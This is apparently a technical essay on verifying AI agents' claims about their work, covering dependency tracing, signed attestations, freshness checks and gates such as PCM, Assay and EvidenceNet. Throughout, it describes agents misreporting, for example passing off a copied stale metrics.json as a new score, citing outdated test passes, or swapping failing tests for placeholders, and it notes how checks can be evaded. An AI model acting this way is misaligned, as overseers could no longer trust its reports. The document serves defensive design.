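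Tracing can also reveal errors in a handwritten list of dependencies. In *Detecting Incorrect Build Rules*, Licker and Rice traced a complete build of each project to work out which outputs depended on which inputs. They modified one input file at a time, or updated its date, then ran the build tool again and checked whether it rebuilt everything it should. They found missing or unnecessary dependencies in about 30 projects, including the Linux kernel, MySQL Server and Redis. One recurring mistake was to list a script but not the modules it imports, which is also the main gap in the DVC pipelines.

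Other researchers have found faster ways to do this. *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2020) compared the declared files with the files each task used during a single full build. It found problems in 324 of 612 projects, including both missing inputs and tasks that could run in the wrong order. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided a full build for most commits by working out the new dependencies from changes to the code. Across 240 commits in 12 projects, its tool reported 1,635 missing dependencies and 663 unnecessary ones, with 32 false alarms.

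These studies cover ordinary software, mostly written by experienced programmers. Together with the DVC replay, they suggest that an agent or its developer is unlikely to write a complete list by hand.

Tracing also has gaps. On Linux, Rattle traces calls to a standard system library, so it misses programs that bypass the library, as Go programs typically do. On a Mac, security rules prevent it from tracing programs that came with the system. Licker and Rice used a more thorough method but ignored programs' requests for the current time and assumed that remote files never change.

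A trace can also miss a dependency on a file that didn't exist. Suppose `eval.py` looks for an optional `local_settings.yaml`, doesn't find it, and uses its default settings. If the agent creates that file later, the next evaluation could give a different score. Licker and Rice recorded only successful attempts to open files, so their trace would miss this dependency.

Rattle hashes files after the command finishes. If an agent starts a six-hour evaluation and overwrites `model.pt` an hour later, Rattle could record the hash of a model that the evaluation never read. A tool can catch this by checking whether the input files changed after the command started. Copying the inputs to a separate folder before the command starts would avoid the problem.

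Agents also often use notebooks and long Python sessions, which are hard to trace. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Java build tools, which run many tasks inside one process. A tracer that works only at the process level will treat every file that any task read as an input to every output. In a notebook, the old model can also stay in memory after the agent saves a new `model.pt`. An evaluation in that session could score the old model without opening a model file, so its trace would look normal. Running the evaluation as a new process solves both problems.

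### Which remedy suits which kind of work

Tracing seems better for an agent that is exploring. The agent doesn't yet know which files it will need, so in a strict sandbox it would get an error whenever it opened a file it hadn't declared. It would probably end up declaring the entire project folder, which would make the list of declared files useless, since any edit in the folder would appear to affect every result. Tracing records what each run read without restricting what the agent can open.

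For the final evaluation, hermetic execution is usually better. By then the agent has chosen the model, script and data to test, and the result will go into a report that other people rely on. An error message delays the agent by a few minutes and prevents a false claim. A trace records an unexpected input but doesn't prevent the run from using it. If `eval.py` accidentally read an old copy of the test data, the trace would show this, but the run would still produce a score, and somebody would have to notice the problem.

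The agent can combine tracing and sandboxing by tracing a trial run of the evaluation, using the trace to list the dependencies, and then running the final evaluation in a sandbox that contains only those files. If the trace missed a dependency, the sandboxed run will often fail, which shows that the list is incomplete. None of the studies above tested either remedy on AI agents, so this advice is based on how the tools work, not on measured results.

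### Rerunning a random sample

Another way to find a faulty list is to rerun some of the checks whose results the system would otherwise reuse, and see whether the answers still match. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call these *shadow* runs. If the system reruns a fraction ρ of the reused checks at each release, then the probability that a faulty list escapes notice over n releases is:

```
P(missed) = (1 − ρ)^n
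```

Suppose a team reruns a random 10% of reused checks at each release, and the evaluation's list omits `cleaning.py`. The probability that the team never reruns the evaluation over 20 releases is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

| Share rerun | Missed after 5 releases | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

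The formula assumes that the system chooses at random and that its choice at one release does not affect the next. It also assumes that in each of the n releases the system reuses the evaluation even though `cleaning.py` has changed, because the fault matters only then. If only one release in ten meets that condition, it would take about 200 releases to get 20 that do.

The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes the fault. In the audit, only 35% of stale reuses plausibly changed the output. If each release brings a new change with a 35% chance of affecting the score, the probability of missing the fault becomes (1 − 0.1 × 0.35)^20, or about 49%. Random variation in scores also makes the fault harder to detect. If a rerun scores 0.90 and the stored result was 0.91, the cause might be an undeclared dependency or just a different random seed.

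Even when sampling works, it can take a long time to reveal a fault. At a sampling rate of 10%, even if every rerun exposes the fault, the team will discover it, on average, at the tenth affected release, after nine have already gone out with stale evidence.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated sampling on the real pipeline histories, again rerunning 10% of reused stages. Adding each missing dependency when a rerun exposed it prevented only 22% of the commits with stale reuse, even assuming that every stale input changed the output. Developers kept adding files, so new gaps appeared while old ones were still undiscovered. Switching a pipeline to automatic import tracking after a rerun exposed its first missing dependency prevented 55%, and using automatic tracking from the start prevented 87%. When a sampled rerun differs from a stored result, the team should change how it produces the dependency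 list and rerun any other results that relied on the old list.

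## Who writes the record and how it proves recency

Suppose that at 11:20, after retraining the model, the agent copies `metrics.json` to another folder and back, which makes the old 0.91 look newer than the model. If a reader asks for provenance and the agent writes a note saying it evaluated model B at 11:20, the reader is no better off, because the note is just another claim by the same agent. An agent that fills in the provenance afterwards might also record B by mistake for a run that used A, because it hashes whatever `model.pt` is on the disk at that point.

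Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, call a model's own account of its work soft evidence, because its value depends on trusting the model. Hard evidence is something a separate program can check without relying on the model, such as a test it can rerun. Of the 12 agent systems they examined, only two documented a gate that requires checkable evidence before the agent can submit its work.

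### Letting the executor write the record

The *executor* is the software that runs the agent's commands. It can directly observe which command it ran, which files it supplied and when the command finished, so it is better suited than the agent to write the record.

Ghosh's *PCM* (2026), short for Proof-Carrying Messages, builds a protocol for messages between agents around this distinction. PCM's log labels a tool result T1 if the agent ran the tool and reported the result itself, and T2 if a separate executor did. The logging service chooses the label according to which program connected to it, so an agent can't get a T2 label by writing "T2" in its own report. In Ghosh's tests, PCM returned "unproven" for all 72 claims that rested only on T1 results.

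This protection fails if the agent can control the executor. Many agents can run shell commands, and if the executor shares the agent's user account, the agent may be able to access the executor's log and signing key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, discusses a similar problem for devices that have to prove what software they are running. The part of the device that takes the measurements must be isolated from the part it measures, and must keep its signing key secret. A separate process is enough for low-risk uses, while a virtual machine or a dedicated chip gives stronger protection.

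A useful record of a run has at least these parts:

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Run ID | The agent can credit the baseline's score to the new model, or count one run as five |
| Command | Nobody can tell an evaluation from a command that copied an old result |
| Input hashes | Nobody can tell which version of the model the run tested |
| Output hashes | Someone can edit the score after the run |
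| Start and finish times from the executor's clock | The only date is the file's, which changes when the agent copies the file |
| Signature | Anyone who can edit the stored record can change the other parts |

With a *digital signature*, the executor signs the record using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since.

The executor should compute the hashes itself, from the same copies of the files that it gives to the command. If it signs a list of hashes supplied by the agent, the signature only adds authority to a claim the executor hasn't checked. PCM's signing service applies this principle to messages by setting each message's ID and time itself and refusing to sign a message in which the agent has already filled them in.

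### in-toto and SLSA attestations

An *attestation* is a signed statement that a named party or system produced a given artifact or observation. in-toto, a framework for recording the steps that produce software, provides a common format. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a *subject*, which identifies one or more artifacts by hash, and a *predicate*, which contains information about them. A separate field identifies the predicate's type so that a program can interpret its contents.

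SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security guidelines for building software. It defines a predicate for build provenance whose fields also suit an evaluation well. Here is a simplified attestation for the 10:00 run, without its signature. A real one would use web addresses for the types and the builder's ID.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{"name": "metrics.json", "digest": {"sha256": "E"}}],
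  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "model evaluation",
      "externalParameters": {"command": "python eval.py"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"uri": "model.pt", "digest": {"sha256": "A"}},
        {"uri": "eval.py",  "digest": {"sha256": "C"}},
        {"uri": "test.csv", "digest": {"sha256": "D"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
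      "builder": {"id": "eval-server-1"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "eval1",
        "startedOn":  "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-12-01T10:00:40Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

In SLSA, `buildDefinition` describes the inputs and `runDetails` describes the run itself. *package v1*, the documentation for in-toto's Go library, recommends a globally unique invocation ID, which would prevent two runs on different machines from sharing the ID `eval1`. Docker, a tool for packaging software, can generate provenance in this format, and its documentation includes examples of the ID and the start and finish times.

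A team may have to combine several sources to produce such statements. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that, for a Bazel build, the build tool has a record of what it ran, the artifact store has the files and their hashes, and the system that launched the build can confirm which machine did the work. None of them can supply the whole statement alone.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, adapt in-toto statements to the work of coding agents. Each statement's subject is usually a commit, and its predicate lists the models and tools involved, the person accountable for the work, and a hash of the log from each contributing agent session. A collector outside the agent's control gathers the logs and signs the statement once the commit exists. Before the code ships, a gate checks the signature and every log's hash, and blocks the release if the statement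 is missing. Kainan and Hershman warn that a missing statement must make the check fail, because GitHub counts a skipped check as satisfied.

They describe a design but report no results from using it. The design would expose an agent that offered the log for one commit as evidence about another. But the statement links whole sessions to a commit, and a session can include a test that passed before the agent's last edit. To detect this, the gate would have to read the log and compare the times of the test and the edit.

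### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a particular statement, but the statement can still be false. An earlier version of SLSA's provenance format states that "there is no option but to trust the builder". If a bug makes the evaluation server record the hash of the wrong file, the server will sign the wrong hash.

The statement can also be incomplete. Its signature is still valid if the server's list of inputs omits `cleaning.py`. Kainan and Hershman point out that their collector records only the sessions that reach it, so a gate must not treat the lack of a recorded bad session as proof that none took place.

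Finally, the statement can be old. The 10:00 attestation is accurate, and its signature will still be valid next month. It also matches the copied `metrics.json`, which still has hash E. Only the predicate, which lists model A, shows the problem.

A program can easily miss this. The Rust library from Sigstore, a project that makes tools for signing software, checks that a statement's subject has a SHA-256 hash but leaves the calling program to check the predicate. If a developer assumed the library checked everything, their program would accept the old score. The signatures-only gate in the 714-pipeline study had a similar weakness.

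### Timestamps, nonces and epoch IDs

The IETF's architecture describes three ways to establish when a piece of evidence was produced. In its terms, an *attester* produces the evidence and a *verifier* checks it. For an agent's evaluation, the executor would be the attester and the program that checks the report would be the verifier.

**Timestamps.** The executor includes the time in the signed statement, and the verifier accepts the statement only if

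```
time now − time in the statement < age limit
```

The age limit has to allow for differences between the two clocks. At 11:30, the score from the 10:00 run is about 89 minutes old, so a one-hour limit would reject it.

The verifier also needs to know whether the time in the statement is when it was signed or when the measurement was taken, because a recently signed statement can contain an old measurement. The IETF allows a separate timestamp for each measurement and makes the signer responsible for ensuring that older values are still fresh when it signs them.

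Timestamps need no extra messages, but both parties need clocks they can trust. This can be difficult even with secure hardware, because many protected processor environments have no clock of their own and must rely on an outside one. An agent that can change the executor's clock can make an old run look new.

A **nonce** is an unpredictable value that the verifier uses once. The verifier sends it to the executor, which includes it in the signed statement. Nobody could have known the value earlier, so the verifier can tell that the executor signed the statement after the nonce was created, even if their clocks disagree.

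This proves when the executor signed, but the measurement could be much older. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce at 11:30:00, the executor adds it to the stored score of 0.91, and a signed reply arrives two seconds later. The exchange is fresh but the score isn't. IETF's remedy is to add the age of the value when the executor signed it:

```
(time reply checked − time nonce sent)
  + (time signed − time measured) < age limit
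```

Here the sum is 2 seconds plus about 89 minutes. The verifier measures the 2 seconds with its own clock but has to trust the executor for the 89 minutes. When a reported evaluation is supposed to be new, it would be safer to send the nonce before the run and have the executor record it when starting the command. A valid reply would then show that the run began after the request, if the executor is honest.

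Nonces require an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to store each one until the reply arrives. They also prevent a team from preparing evidence in advance. If an evaluation takes six hours and can't start until the nonce arrives, everyone who asks for new proof has to wait six hours.

A central service periodically sends the same identifier, called an **epoch ID**, to every executor and verifier. The executor puts the latest ID in its statement, and the verifier checks that it is current. Because they share the ID, the verifier doesn't have to store a separate value for each request. Only the central service needs a clock.

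The IDs can reach different machines at different times, so the verifier should accept a few recent IDs, which means it also accepts slightly older evidence. As with nonces, a current ID shows when the executor signed a statement but not when it measured the value.

The central service and its network also become points of failure. Someone who can alter the IDs could keep every participant in the same epoch indefinitely, so that old evidence never expires. Signing the IDs prevents this, and numbering the messages can reveal missing or reordered ones. Neither measure stops an attacker from delaying the messages, so a verifier that receives new IDs late may accept evidence from a past epoch.

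Like any age limit, these methods can't detect whether the thing being tested has changed. The IETF acknowledges that the state can always change just after the attester produces its evidence, and aims only for evidence recent enough for the verifier to accept.

### Expiring metadata in The Update Framework

Software updaters have a closely related problem. An attacker who controls a download server can't forge the developer's signature, but can keep offering an old release that the developer signed. If that release has a known security flaw, users who install it are exposed.

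The Update Framework (TUF), which researchers began developing in 2009, addresses this with signed files that describe the available software. Each has a version number and an expiry date. A small *timestamp file* identifies the latest *snapshot*, which lists the current versions of the other descriptions. According to The Update Framework's specification, an updater does roughly the following:

1. It notes the time at which the update starts.
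2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature.
3. It rejects the file if its version number is lower than the last one it accepted. This prevents a *rollback attack*, in which someone offers an older version.
4. It rejects the file if it had expired when the update started. This limits a *freeze attack*, in which someone keeps sending the same old files to hide newer ones.
5. It uses the snapshot to find the current descriptions, which contain the hashes of the software itself.

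A team could publish a similar file about the model:

```
{"version": 8, "model.pt": "B", "expires": "2026-12-01T12:00:00Z"}
```

A verifier with no access to the agent's disk could then see that the model hash in the 10:00 attestation is A, not B, and reject the score. It would also reject version 7 of the file, which lists model A, if that version had expired or the verifier had already seen version 8.

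The scheme depends on promptly telling whoever signs the file about each new model. If the agent retrains the model at 11:00 but the signing service isn't notified until noon, the old score will pass as current for an hour.

TUF's main drawback is that somebody has to keep signing the timestamp file. An automated service normally does this, so its key has to stay on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. The damage from a theft is limited because other keys, which the developer can keep offline, authorise the software. If the service stops, updaters will eventually reject descriptions that are still correct. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF because it addresses such a narrow threat. The threat seems less narrow for agents, since they can present old results by accident.

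The version check also requires a stored version number from an earlier update. An updater on a new machine has none, so it can rely only on the expiry date. Verifiers that start in a fresh container for every task would have the same weakness unless they stored the last version number outside the container.

An attacker who steals enough keys can cause the opposite problem by publishing a very high version number. Genuine updates then look like rollbacks. TUF recovers by replacing the keys and having updaters delete the affected files.

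A sound design can still be implemented incorrectly. According to Cybersecurity Help, early versions of TUF's Go implementation did not perform rollback checks correctly for most of the signed files, so an attacker could make updaters install older software.

### How PCM accepts a result that no longer holds

PCM combines executor-written records with protection against repeated messages. When one agent tells another that the tests passed, the process works like this:

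1. The first agent asks to run the tests. A signing service, which the agent can't control, records the request in a log.
2. An executor runs the tests and reports the result to the signing service, which adds it to the log.
3. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message. The signing service adds the time and a nonce, then signs the message.
4. The receiver's software checks the signature, confirms that the records come from the log and belong to the sender's run, and marks the claim "proven", "unproven" or "failed".

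The log is a *Merkle log*, so the receiver can confirm that a record is in the log by checking a few hashes, without seeing the other records. By default, the receiver also rejects messages that were signed more than five minutes ago or that it has already accepted.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real test runs, file writes, web requests and human approvals. Of these, 712 made false or unsupported claims of 16 kinds. PCM's receiver accepted 10 of the 712 (1.4%), while a receiver using plain A2A, a standard for messages between agents, accepted all 712.

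In all 10 cases, the sender cited evidence that was real but out of date. In five, a test suite passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and the sender cited the first version. The messages themselves were new, so the protection against old messages didn't help.

The 1.4% figure is a poor guide to how PCM would perform in practice, because it depends on how many false claims of each kind Ghosh included. PCM accepted all 10 false claims in which a later event had undone a genuine result. If most of an agent's false claims were of this kind, PCM would miss most of them.

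Ghosh explains that a PCM claim means a call ran and succeeded, not that nothing has changed since. The sender also chooses which records to attach, so it can include the pass and leave out the later failure. Ghosh recommends three further checks for a receiver that needs to know the current state:

- **Age.** Reject evidence if its *oldest* record is too old. Using the newest record wouldn't work, because the sender could attach a recent one to make the evidence look fresh.
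- **Last change.** If the receiver knows when the code or other object last changed, reject evidence from before that time.
- **File contents.** If the claim is about a file that the receiver has, hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the claim.

The receivers in the benchmark did not apply these checks. The last-change check should catch the five old test results if the receiver knows when the code changed. Comparing file contents should catch the five old writes if the receiver has the current file. Ghosh notes that, of the three checks, only this comparison completely rules out a later change.

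Ghosh also proposes two changes to the protocol. One would require the sender to include every record from its run between the cited result and the message. These records would show whether the same tests failed later, but not whether other agents or programs had made changes. Each extra record would add about 1 KB.

The other change would make the executor test a fresh copy of a specified commit and record its Git tree ID, a hash of the project's tracked files. The receiver could compare this ID with that of the code it is about to merge. Ghosh advises against running the tests in the agent's own folder, because a configuration file that Git ignores could change the result without changing the ID. A comparison like this would be the most useful addition to the `metrics.json` example, because it ties the result to a version instead of a time.

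PCM adds little delay. The receiver checks a message in about a millisecond, although the sender may have to wait about a second for the log to provide proof of a new record. The signing service is the larger risk because it uses one key to sign the messages, the permissions and the log. Anyone who stole that key could forge all three.

### Checking the copied metrics.json

The copy from 11:20 shows which checks would prevent the false claim. In the table's scenario, the executor recorded the 10:00 run and a verifier checks the file at 11:30.

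| Check | Result for the copy |
|---|---|
| The file is newer than `model.pt` | Passes, because its date is 11:20 |
| The file's hash matches a signed attestation | Passes, because the contents are the same |
| The run finished within the past day | Passes, because it finished at 10:00:40 |
| The executor signed its reply with a new nonce | Passes if the executor signs the stored result again |
| The run began after the verifier sent a nonce | Fails |
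| The run began after the last change to the model | Fails |
| The model hash in the attestation matches the current model | Fails, because A is not B |

The last check is the best choice for most claims about a model. It doesn't depend on clocks, and the old score would still pass if the agent had changed only the documentation. If the claim is that the agent ran a new evaluation, a nonce sent before the run is better, because a matching model hash can't show that a new run took place.

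The agent could also ask the executor to make the copy. The executor would then sign an accurate attestation that a command ran at 11:20 and produced a file with hash E. That attestation would pass both checks on when the run began, but it would list the command as `cp` instead of `python eval.py`, and the listed inputs would not include a model.

The verifier therefore has to decide in advance which command and inputs it expects, and reject an attestation that lacks them. PCM does part of this for tests by accepting only plain commands that begin with one of 42 known test programs. It rejects `pytest || true`, which reports success even when the tests fail. Ghosh still tells receivers to compare the exact command with the ones they accept, because many test programs have options that report success without running any tests.

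## Checking a claim before it is accepted

A gate compares a claim with a record of what happened and rejects the claim if they don't match. It needs a list, written before the agent reports, of what the record must contain. For the claim that the new model scores 0.91, the list might require a run of `python eval.py` on `test.csv` and the current `model.pt`, with a result that rounds to 0.91. The gate would look up the run the agent cites and check it against the list. The 10:00 run used the right command and test data but tested model A, so the gate would reject the claim and tell the agent to evaluate model B.

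*Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coordinating coding agents, contains a similar rule for closing a task. In simplified form:

```
close a task only if, for every required claim q,
there is a record e with
    e.claim   = q
    e.version = hash of the current version
    e.result  = pass
```

The required claims have to be specific, because evidence for one claim is often useless for another. *Loop Engineering* treats a local test, a successful build, an accepted deployment request and a health check as support for different claims. In the "deployed and healthy" case, a gate that required a health result naming the new commit would have stopped the report. Ghosh notes that a 404 error proves that an agent reached a server, even though the agent didn't get the page it wanted.

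Writing the list in advance also stops an agent from choosing whichever check it passed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues on when anyone can check a claim about an AI agent, such as "a person approves every external email". They conclude that someone must first specify the policy, its scope, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the decision rule.

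### A gate for code changes

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a gate that decides, without consulting a language model, whether to merge a code change. Each claim, such as "tests pass", is about a module, usually a folder of code, and carries a hash of that module and everything it imports, directly or indirectly. If any of that code changes, the hash no longer matches and the claim is stale.

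Tiwari and colleagues simulated edits to five public repositories to compare hashing a module and its imports with two simpler methods. Hashing the whole repository marked every claim as stale after any edit. Hashing only the module missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed rechecking after edits to four modules. Including the imports missed none, and flagged between 8% and 82% of claims, depending on how closely the modules depended on each other. It missed none partly because the researchers used the same map of imports to decide which claims needed rechecking. If their software failed to detect an import, the test wouldn't count the claims missed as a result.

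The gate also guards against evidence that is fresh but worthless. For a "tests pass" claim, the command must look like a real test program and produce output, and the number of tests must not fall unless a person approves. In one scenario, a scripted agent broke the code and replaced the failing test with a placeholder. The remaining tests passed and a careless reviewer accepted the result, but the gate blocked the change because fewer tests had run.

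The gate blocked all nine kinds of bad behaviour that the researchers scripted and let three honest changes through. The researchers designed the gate and the scenarios together, so a perfect score was likely. If an agent weakened a test without removing it, the number of tests would stay the same, and the change might get through if the reviewer missed it.

### EvidenceNet and its list of observations

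A gate for code can hash the files, but the state of a network is harder to check because it is spread over many routers. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* describes EvidenceNet, a gate for teams of agents that each control one router. An agent can see that its own router accepted a command, but not whether the other routers now behave as intended.

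EvidenceNet relies on a *completion contract*, a fixed list of the observations needed to show the job is done. Each entry names a router, an exact query, a rule for reading the answer and deciding whether it shows success, and a freshness rule. If two routers should exchange routes, each must list the other as a neighbour, so the contract needs an observation from both.

The process works like this:

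1. Agents propose configuration changes. Trusted software checks that each change is within the agent's authority and sends it to the router.
2. After the changes, the software runs the queries in the contract. A program called the *broker* turns each answer into a record with the router, the command, the full output and its hash, the time, and the current *epoch*.
3. The gate checks that no observation is missing and that each record came from the right router and command. It also checks that each record is current and meets its success condition.
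4. A language model called the *verifier* reads the records and judges whether they support each required observation. It can block completion, but it can't override a failed rule.
5. The gate runs again just before the system declares the job complete.

The epoch is a counter that goes up after every successful configuration command. Evidence from an earlier epoch is stale. If the broker queries one router in epoch 7 and an agent then reconfigures another, the epoch becomes 8 and the first router's answer is now stale, even if the change couldn't have affected it. This wastes some queries, but it avoids relying on dependency lists that may be incomplete, because every recorded change invalidates all earlier evidence.

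In the first experiment, the researchers replayed 45 sets of commands from agents' runs. The network ended up in the required state in 32 cases, and the gate accepted exactly those 32. A baseline given only the commands and their immediate results rejected all 45. This shows that accepted commands aren't enough to establish success, though the baseline could not have done better because it never received later observations.

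The experiment on misplaced evidence from the first section shows in more detail what the fixed rules add. Each row covers nine cases:

| Evidence | Was the network working? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| Substituted record | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| Left over from before a fault | No | 9 | 0 |
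| Collected after the fault | No | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rules blocked all 27 cases that the content-only check wrongly accepted, and adding the verifier changed none of the decisions.

Another experiment tested the verifier on defects that the gate's rules didn't cover. The researchers took six clean sets of records and made four altered copies of each. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, another contained output from a command that wasn't in the contract, a third included an observation that a later observation contradicted, and the last presented a monitoring summary as raw router output. All the defects were visible in the text.

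Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered sets and gave the same answers on every repeat. A small rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six clean sets. The researchers had written it for these four defects, so it would probably miss other kinds. Both language models were also well behind the best available in late 2026.

EvidenceNet's guarantees hold only if the broker, the gate and the rest of the trusted software are free of tampering and the routers report their own state accurately. Every change must also go through EvidenceNet. If an engineer logs in to a router directly and changes a setting, the epoch stays the same and the old evidence still counts as current. The contract must also list every requirement, because the gate can't check one that is missing.

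Timing is another weakness. The broker collects its answers one after another, so they don't describe the network at a single moment. Routers can also take a while to settle after a change, and waiting for a fixed time doesn't prove that they have settled.

The experiments used only six tasks on small virtual networks with one release of one routing program. They are good evidence that the rules work as designed, but weak evidence about large networks where several people and agents make changes at once.

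### EA-Graph and the exact content behind a claim

EvidenceNet discards all its evidence after any change. EA-Graph, the system from Hsu and colleagues, tries to discard only the claims that a change affects. Checking whole files is too coarse: it flagged about 88 behaviours in their test projects when only about 17 were affected. EA-Graph instead uses links called *anchors* to tie each claim to the particular values and pieces of logic that the earlier check used, and stores a hash of each.

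They illustrate this with a pricing program. A table in `rates.py` holds a rate of 0.10 for "base" customers and 0.80 for "vip" customers. An agent has verified that its own copy of the program handles both correctly, and EA-Graph has stored a separate claim for each. Then an update to the original program arrives, with the base rate unchanged and the vip rate missing:

- The hash of the base rate still matches, so the first claim is *unaffected*.
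- The vip rate is no longer the content that the agent checked, and there is no new value to compare with. The second claim is *unprovable*.
- If the update had contained a different vip rate, the second claim would have been *affected*, and the agent could have checked it again.

The program reads these rates under other names, `BASE_RATE` and `ACTIVE_RATE`. EA-Graph follows each name to the table entry behind it before computing the hash. Otherwise, EA-Graph could miss a change to the entry when checking a claim tied to `ACTIVE_RATE`.

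EA-Graph also separates the status of a claim from the decision about what to do with the code. The agent can keep the vip rate of 0.80, which was correct when last checked, while withdrawing the claim that it matches the current original. Without this distinction, an agent might delete working code just because it can no longer prove the code is right.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method in seven generated software projects, so they knew exactly which claims each update affected. An agent had to maintain a TypeScript copy of a Python program that it could read but not run. An update then arrived with no version history. About 18 values had changed, one behaviour performed two operations in a different order, and three definitions were missing. The agent had to label each of the 96 behaviours as unaffected, affected or unprovable.

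The agent had EA-Graph's anchored claims, ordinary written notes covering the same checks, or no record. The researchers ran each setup once per project with Claude Haiku 4.5 and once with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 42 sessions. They used an F1 score to measure how well the agent identified the affected and unprovable behaviours. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent misses a behaviour or flags one wrongly.

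| Model | Record available | Median score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Anchored claims | 1.000 | 0.364 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Written notes | 0.270 | 0.000 |
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 0.286 | 0.000 |
| Sonnet 5 | Anchored claims | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet 5 | Written notes | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Sonnet 5 | None | 1.000 | 0.694 |

With Haiku, anchored claims beat both alternatives in all seven projects, and written notes did not detectably help. Sonnet often managed without anchors by comparing the updated program with the data in its own copy, which still reflected the previous version. Anchored claims never did worse with Sonnet, but the differences were too few to be statistically significant.

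In 13 of the 14 sessions with anchors, the agent's answer was identical to the list that EA-Graph gave it. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a correct record produces correct answers when the agent accepts it. In the remaining session, Haiku received a correct list but rejected most of it in its reasoning, and scored 0.364. A gate would avoid this problem by applying the list directly.

In two of the Sonnet sessions without anchors, the agents relied on stale evidence. They found compiled files left over from an older version of the Python program and compared the update with those, so they also flagged changes that the earlier verification had already covered. These sessions scored 0.694 and 0.718, the lowest scores among the Sonnet sessions.

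The wording of the question also mattered. An early version asked which behaviours were affected by "something they depend on". Agents often counted a file as something a behaviour depends on, and by that reading almost every behaviour was affected. When the researchers asked instead about the specific values and logic each behaviour uses, the median score with anchors rose from 0.67 to 1.000. A gate's list of requirements should be equally precise.

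An agent can know which claims are stale and still fail to repair the code. In one session, Haiku correctly identified all 17 changed behaviours, but then rewrote the data file so badly that its program went from passing 520 of 576 hidden tests to passing none.

Real projects would be harder because a real record can omit an anchor, whereas the researchers knew what every behaviour depended on. A change to the omitted value would produce no warning, just as with an undeclared dependency. Hsu and colleagues suggest comparing the anchors with a separate scan of what the code reads, which would expose some of these omissions.

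### Matching numbers to result files

EvidenceNet and EA-Graph need records that somebody set up in advance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker for finished research papers, where the only evidence may be a folder of files that the agent left behind. The checker uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the words around them. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
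2. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to the same number. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores how well the words around each matching value fit the words around the claim.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, called *decoys*. If any decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence.

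The score in step 3 is

```
score = shared words / (√(distinct words in both) × √(words around the claim))
```

The checker certifies a claim if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. It labels the claim "unattributed" if the number appears in the files but the score fails either test, and "untraced" if the search finds no usable match.

One paper stated that a half-chain entropy, a quantity from physics, rose to 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contained a value of 0.87487 labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. This match scored 0.38, higher than any of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, so the checker certified the claim. For the reported 0.1000 that matched 24 entries, the best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11. The checker left that claim unattributed, and human annotators agreed that the number had the wrong source.

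Annotators judged that 78 of the 85 claims the checker certified (92%) were traceable to the right result. But the checker certified only about 23% of the claims in the papers, and only about a third of the traceable ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each claim and the three best matches from the files, and asked it to judge the claim. This table covers 129 claims that they had not used to tune any of the methods, of which 94 were traceable:

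| Method | Claims accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of traceable claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Both the checker and Opus 5.5 | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The 54% is higher than the checker would achieve on a typical paper, because the researchers included extra claims that the checker had certified. Opus found far more of the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 labelled claims that lacked proper support, while the checker accepted 7. When both accepted a claim, they were almost always right.

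The score, which compares the surrounding words, is mainly useful against misattributed numbers, and the decoy test against invented ones. Comparing the words alone raised the share of correct acceptances from 77% to 92%, and the decoy test didn't raise it further. But when the researchers fed the checker numbers that were wrong by design, the decoy test cut the share that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

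Neither would catch the error in the `metrics.json` example. Suppose the agent had written "the new model has an accuracy of 0.91", and the checker compared the words *new*, *model* and *accuracy* with *accuracy*, *metrics* and *json*. They share one word out of five, so the score would be 1/(√5 × √3), or about 0.26. If no other result file contained a similar number, the checker would certify the claim. The checker can link the number to a result, but it can't tell which model the result belongs to because the file doesn't record that.

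### What rules and language models each catch

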